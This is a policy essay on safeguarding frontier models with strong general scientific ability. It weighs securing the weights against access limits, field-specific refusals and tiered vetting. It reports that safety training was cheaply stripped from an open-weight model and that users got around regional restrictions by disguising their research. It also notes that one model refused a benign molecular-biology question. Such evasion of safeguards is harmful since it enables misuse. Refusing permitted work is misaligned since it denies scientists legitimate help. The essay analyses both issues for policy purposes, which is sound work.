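The program would also get the model without most of its safeguards. Developers block dangerous requests partly with classifiers, separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and isn't included in the weights. The model's training to refuse such requests is part of the weights, but it can be weak. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers turned off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

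Even a model that refuses reliably may stop refusing once someone else has its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

Security addresses this case directly if it is strong enough. A model that could transform a weapons program may need SL5 security. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, considers SL5 impossible for now.

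Preventing the theft would not necessarily stop the government from using the model, however, because it could try to open an account.

### A paying customer with a laboratory

A researcher at a well-equipped laboratory could buy an ordinary subscription to the same model and seek its help in making a virus spread more easily. The model could help choose between hypotheses, plan experiments and work out why a procedure failed. Securing the weights, even against intelligence agencies, would not prevent this use.

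Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse, some of it biological, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, scientists got around Claude's regional access restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

In May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that the proposal involved making the virus more transmissible and dangerous. Barmann's *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (2026) attributes what seems to be the same research to a foreign military laboratory.

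If that is right, the customer was part of a state. Better security may therefore lead some governments to use the product instead of stealing the model, in which case they at least have to deal with the company's safeguards.

Anthropic banned the accounts, which it could do because it hosted the model and could see how people were using it. But it did not accuse the scientists of intending harm and, according to The New York Times, was uncertain about their aims. Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines. The request for help with a grant application makes the case harder to judge, because writing one draws on ordinary scientific skills, such as framing a question and justifying a method. A filter designed to detect only laboratory recipes might have missed it.

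The measures that can help here are identity checks, monitoring, refusals and limits on who gets a model's full abilities. Most of these are release restrictions, and none depends on how well the company protects the weights from theft.

### The case for carrying the design over

Security suits general scientific ability particularly well in one respect, because nobody has to foresee which field will become dangerous. A refusal has to target something, such as work on viruses, while secure storage protects the whole model, including abilities the company never thought to test. This advantage matters a lot because the best argument for a general threshold is that existing categories miss some dangers.

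Security also protects against the most capable actors. A state has the money and staff to turn a model's advice into a working weapon, and once it has its own copy of the weights, the developer can't cut off its access. Google points out that protecting the weights generally helps against both misuse and the risks from AI research.

Legitimate scientists keep their access under a security-first response, and the companies have been trying to widen that access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and extended the company's research credits beyond biology, aiming to "radically accelerate scientific discovery". Those scientists would probably not notice if Anthropic moved its weights from SL3 to SL4 protection.

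A security-first response makes false alarms less harmful, which matters because the threshold is so hard to measure. If a company wrongly decides that a model has crossed it, perhaps because the model proved a famous theorem, extra security causes the company expense and inconvenience. A release restriction would also affect every scientist who had been relying on the model.

Other safeguards depend on security too. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can watch for suspicious use, limit how much people use it, revoke their access, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy. If it discovers after six months that the model is dangerous in some unexpected way, it can still act, unless the model has already been stolen.

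Finally, keeping the weights secure allows time to prepare. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways of making them and give policymakers recommendations for early detection. Governments would need time to act on these recommendations, and would have less if a hostile state already had the model.

### The case against it

The main objection to a security-first response is that much of the harm from science would come from people who can get the model legitimately. Few organizations could train a frontier successor, and several of them already have strong models. Far more organizations have a laboratory that could modify a virus. Most of these laboratories couldn't steal a model from a well-defended company, but any of them could try to subscribe. Securing the weights therefore removes a smaller share of the danger in biology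 than in AI research.

Bottlenecks also vary by field. Scarce materials hold back a nuclear program, while a biological one needs a laboratory and people who can work in it. Parts of mathematics may have no serious bottleneck apart from the skill itself. A company that sets its security by asking who could exploit a stolen model would get a different answer for each field.

Bottlenecks also restrain customers, since most subscribers don't have a laboratory. This is a point in favor of the security-first design, because it makes the average customer much less worrying. But the customers who do have a laboratory often know enough to disguise what they are doing.

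A security-first response is also expensive. According to GovAI, Karnofsky stresses how much effort Anthropic needed to implement even its ASL-3 protections, and the company has concluded that meeting some of its older commitments alone would be prohibitively expensive. A company might accept that burden for a model that could automate its own research department, but it is harder to accept for a model that is good at science in general.

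The expense of stronger security is hardest to justify when people can download a comparable model. Google says that stronger security has limited benefit if a model can't do much more than public models with weaker protection. It also allows itself to skip its recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Some evidence suggests that open models are already close to closed ones on routine work. In a small comparison, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like compound, helps remove human DNA from patient samples so that researchers can find the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, scored the older Claude Opus 5's answer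 at 75 percent and the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85 percent, including one that cost five cents.

The comparison slightly favors the open models, because both of those answers came from models at maximum effort, while Claude Opus 5 ran one setting lower. At that lower setting, the open models scored between 60 and 75 percent, and none beat Claude Opus 5. Quick also wrote the question and graded the answers himself, and a single question about published research can't show whether open models are as good at original science. Still, the result makes it doubtful that refusing this kind of question protects anyone.

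Security can delay wide access to a model's capabilities only until open models catch up. If open models are six months behind the best closed ones, perfect security delays wide access to an equivalent model by about six months. That delay could be very valuable if somebody uses it to prepare, but it has to be weighed against the burden of securing each new model.

### Security alone

Nobody seems to have argued in print that general scientific ability should trigger only security measures. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement does trigger only security measures, but it covers just AI research.

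A defender of a security-first response might argue that the existing thresholds for biology and cybersecurity already address dangerous customers, so a general threshold needs to add only security. This is sensible, but it relies on those thresholds to deal with the customer who has a laboratory, so it is in effect an argument for combining security with limits in dangerous fields.

A security-first response without limits on use makes sense mainly for a model that a company doesn't sell. Even then, the company would need some control over what its staff and the model itself did with that scientific ability, especially if the company had a laboratory.

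### Security plus limits in dangerous fields

This combination is close to what the companies do now. For known biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and exempts some trusted users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for the company's life sciences model, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes sponsored access for academic laboratories, which must apply and meet the company's conditions.

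The most developed arguments for this approach come from cybersecurity, where its advocates call it differential access. The idea is to give defenders more help than attackers can get. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a proposal from a think tank on AI policy, describes three levels:

- **Promote access.** Developers spread lower-risk abilities widely and encourage important defenders to use them.
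- **Manage access.** They control who gets medium-risk abilities and give priority to certain defenders.
- **Deny by default.** They limit the most dangerous abilities, comparable to those of nation-states, to a few selected defenders.

Developers must also choose which defenders to help first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends starting with highly critical organizations that have mature security and can adopt AI quickly, and with equally critical ones that will need extra support. A large bank might be ready to use a new tool at once, while a rural hospital might need someone to install it and explain the results.

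OpenAI makes a similar argument for biology in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026), which says frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders and announces expanded access for vetted developers and US government partners.

The analogy with cybersecurity is imperfect because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine usually takes many months to test and manufacture. A short head start therefore helps defenders less in biology. Advocates could reply that defenders should get more time, and that they can prepare in some ways beforehand, such as by developing better ways to detect an outbreak.

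Field-specific limits also block useful research, as the saponin question showed. Companies can only partly fix this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that after the 85 percent cut in that model's biology refusals, Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Some of the remaining refusals would affect people working on vaccines and antidotes, who may have the most to gain from the model.

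The usual answer is to exempt trusted users, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. A well-known university will qualify more easily than a small clinic in a poor country. Affiliation with an established institution also doesn't guarantee good intentions, since the chikungunya research apparently came from one.

The strongest argument for this design is that outsiders can check whether the limits work. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and received updated versions on November 6, before the release on November 17. SecureBio could find the weak refusals because it knew what the model should refuse. A tester asked to check whether a model refuses dangerous science in general would hardly know what to test first.

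The design is weakest in fields left off its list. Security partly covers this gap because it protects all of the model's abilities from theft, including those in unlisted fields, but it does not stop customers from using the unlisted ones.

### Access limits based on general ability

Toh and Jain come closest to defending release restrictions based on general ability itself. They would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use learning-tier systems, even anonymously. Exploration-tier systems, meant for research and development, would require registration, identity checks and usage records, and these requirements would become stricter as capability rises. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organizations with a legitimate need, and nobody could download their weights.

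A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any one of four factors, which are its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field where people use it, and its intended use and safety record. A developer therefore couldn't lower the tier of a very capable model by selling it as a teaching aid. An independent body would define the tiers, so companies would have less discretion over their own thresholds.

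This design could catch a customer with a laboratory even in a field that nobody had thought to restrict. It would also leave a record of who had used a model, which investigators could check if something went wrong.

But even Toh and Jain don't want to rely on general ability for the most important decision, whether a model belongs in the exploration tier or the frontier tier. They think tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, should count most. Their scheme would therefore be unclear about where to place a model that was brilliant at mathematics and harmless at everything else. Its results on the dangerous-capability tests would favor the exploration tier, but the description "at or near the frontier" would favor the frontier tier.

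A security-first response would greatly hinder science. Toh and Jain put scientific experimentation in the exploration tier, below the frontier, so a scientist who wanted the best model would need access through a vetted organization. This is nearly the opposite of giving 10,000 scientists cheap subscriptions.

An example shows how much the breadth of a restriction matters. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scientists who want a model intend harm, and a background check catches 90 percent of those 10 but wrongly rejects 2 percent of the others.

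| Who must pass the check | Harmful applicants rejected | Innocent applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 scientists | 9 | About 200 |
| Only the 500 who want help with dangerous biology, including all 10 who intend harm | 9 | About 10 |

The narrower check rejects far fewer innocent people than the broad one, and it stops just as many dangerous people if the company has chosen the right field. If five of the ten dangerous people were working on something that nobody had thought to restrict, the narrower check would miss all five, while the broad one would catch four or five of them.

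Toh and Jain could reduce the burden by having the independent body vet whole universities instead of individuals. But then everyone a university employed would get access, including anyone with bad intentions. Their scheme would also need wide international support, because scientists who couldn't get the best closed models could turn to open ones from a country that hadn't adopted the scheme.

Anthropic's recommendation to the industry about state-backed users is close to this design. Broad research skill triggers it, but the developer only has to prevent catastrophic uses, which it could do with narrow refusals and without denying access to users such as geologists.

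For now, security combined with limits in dangerous fields looks like the best of these designs, because it addresses theft and the most worrying customers while placing a tolerable burden on everyone else. Record-keeping is the part of Toh and Jain's proposal most worth adding. If high general ability triggered identity checks and usage records instead of refusals, a company would have some chance of noticing a dangerous project in a field it hadn't restricted. Scientists would give up some privacy but keep access to the model. These measures would not catch everyone, because people can hide their location and purpose, as the scientists Anthropic banned had done, although Anthropic eventually found them.
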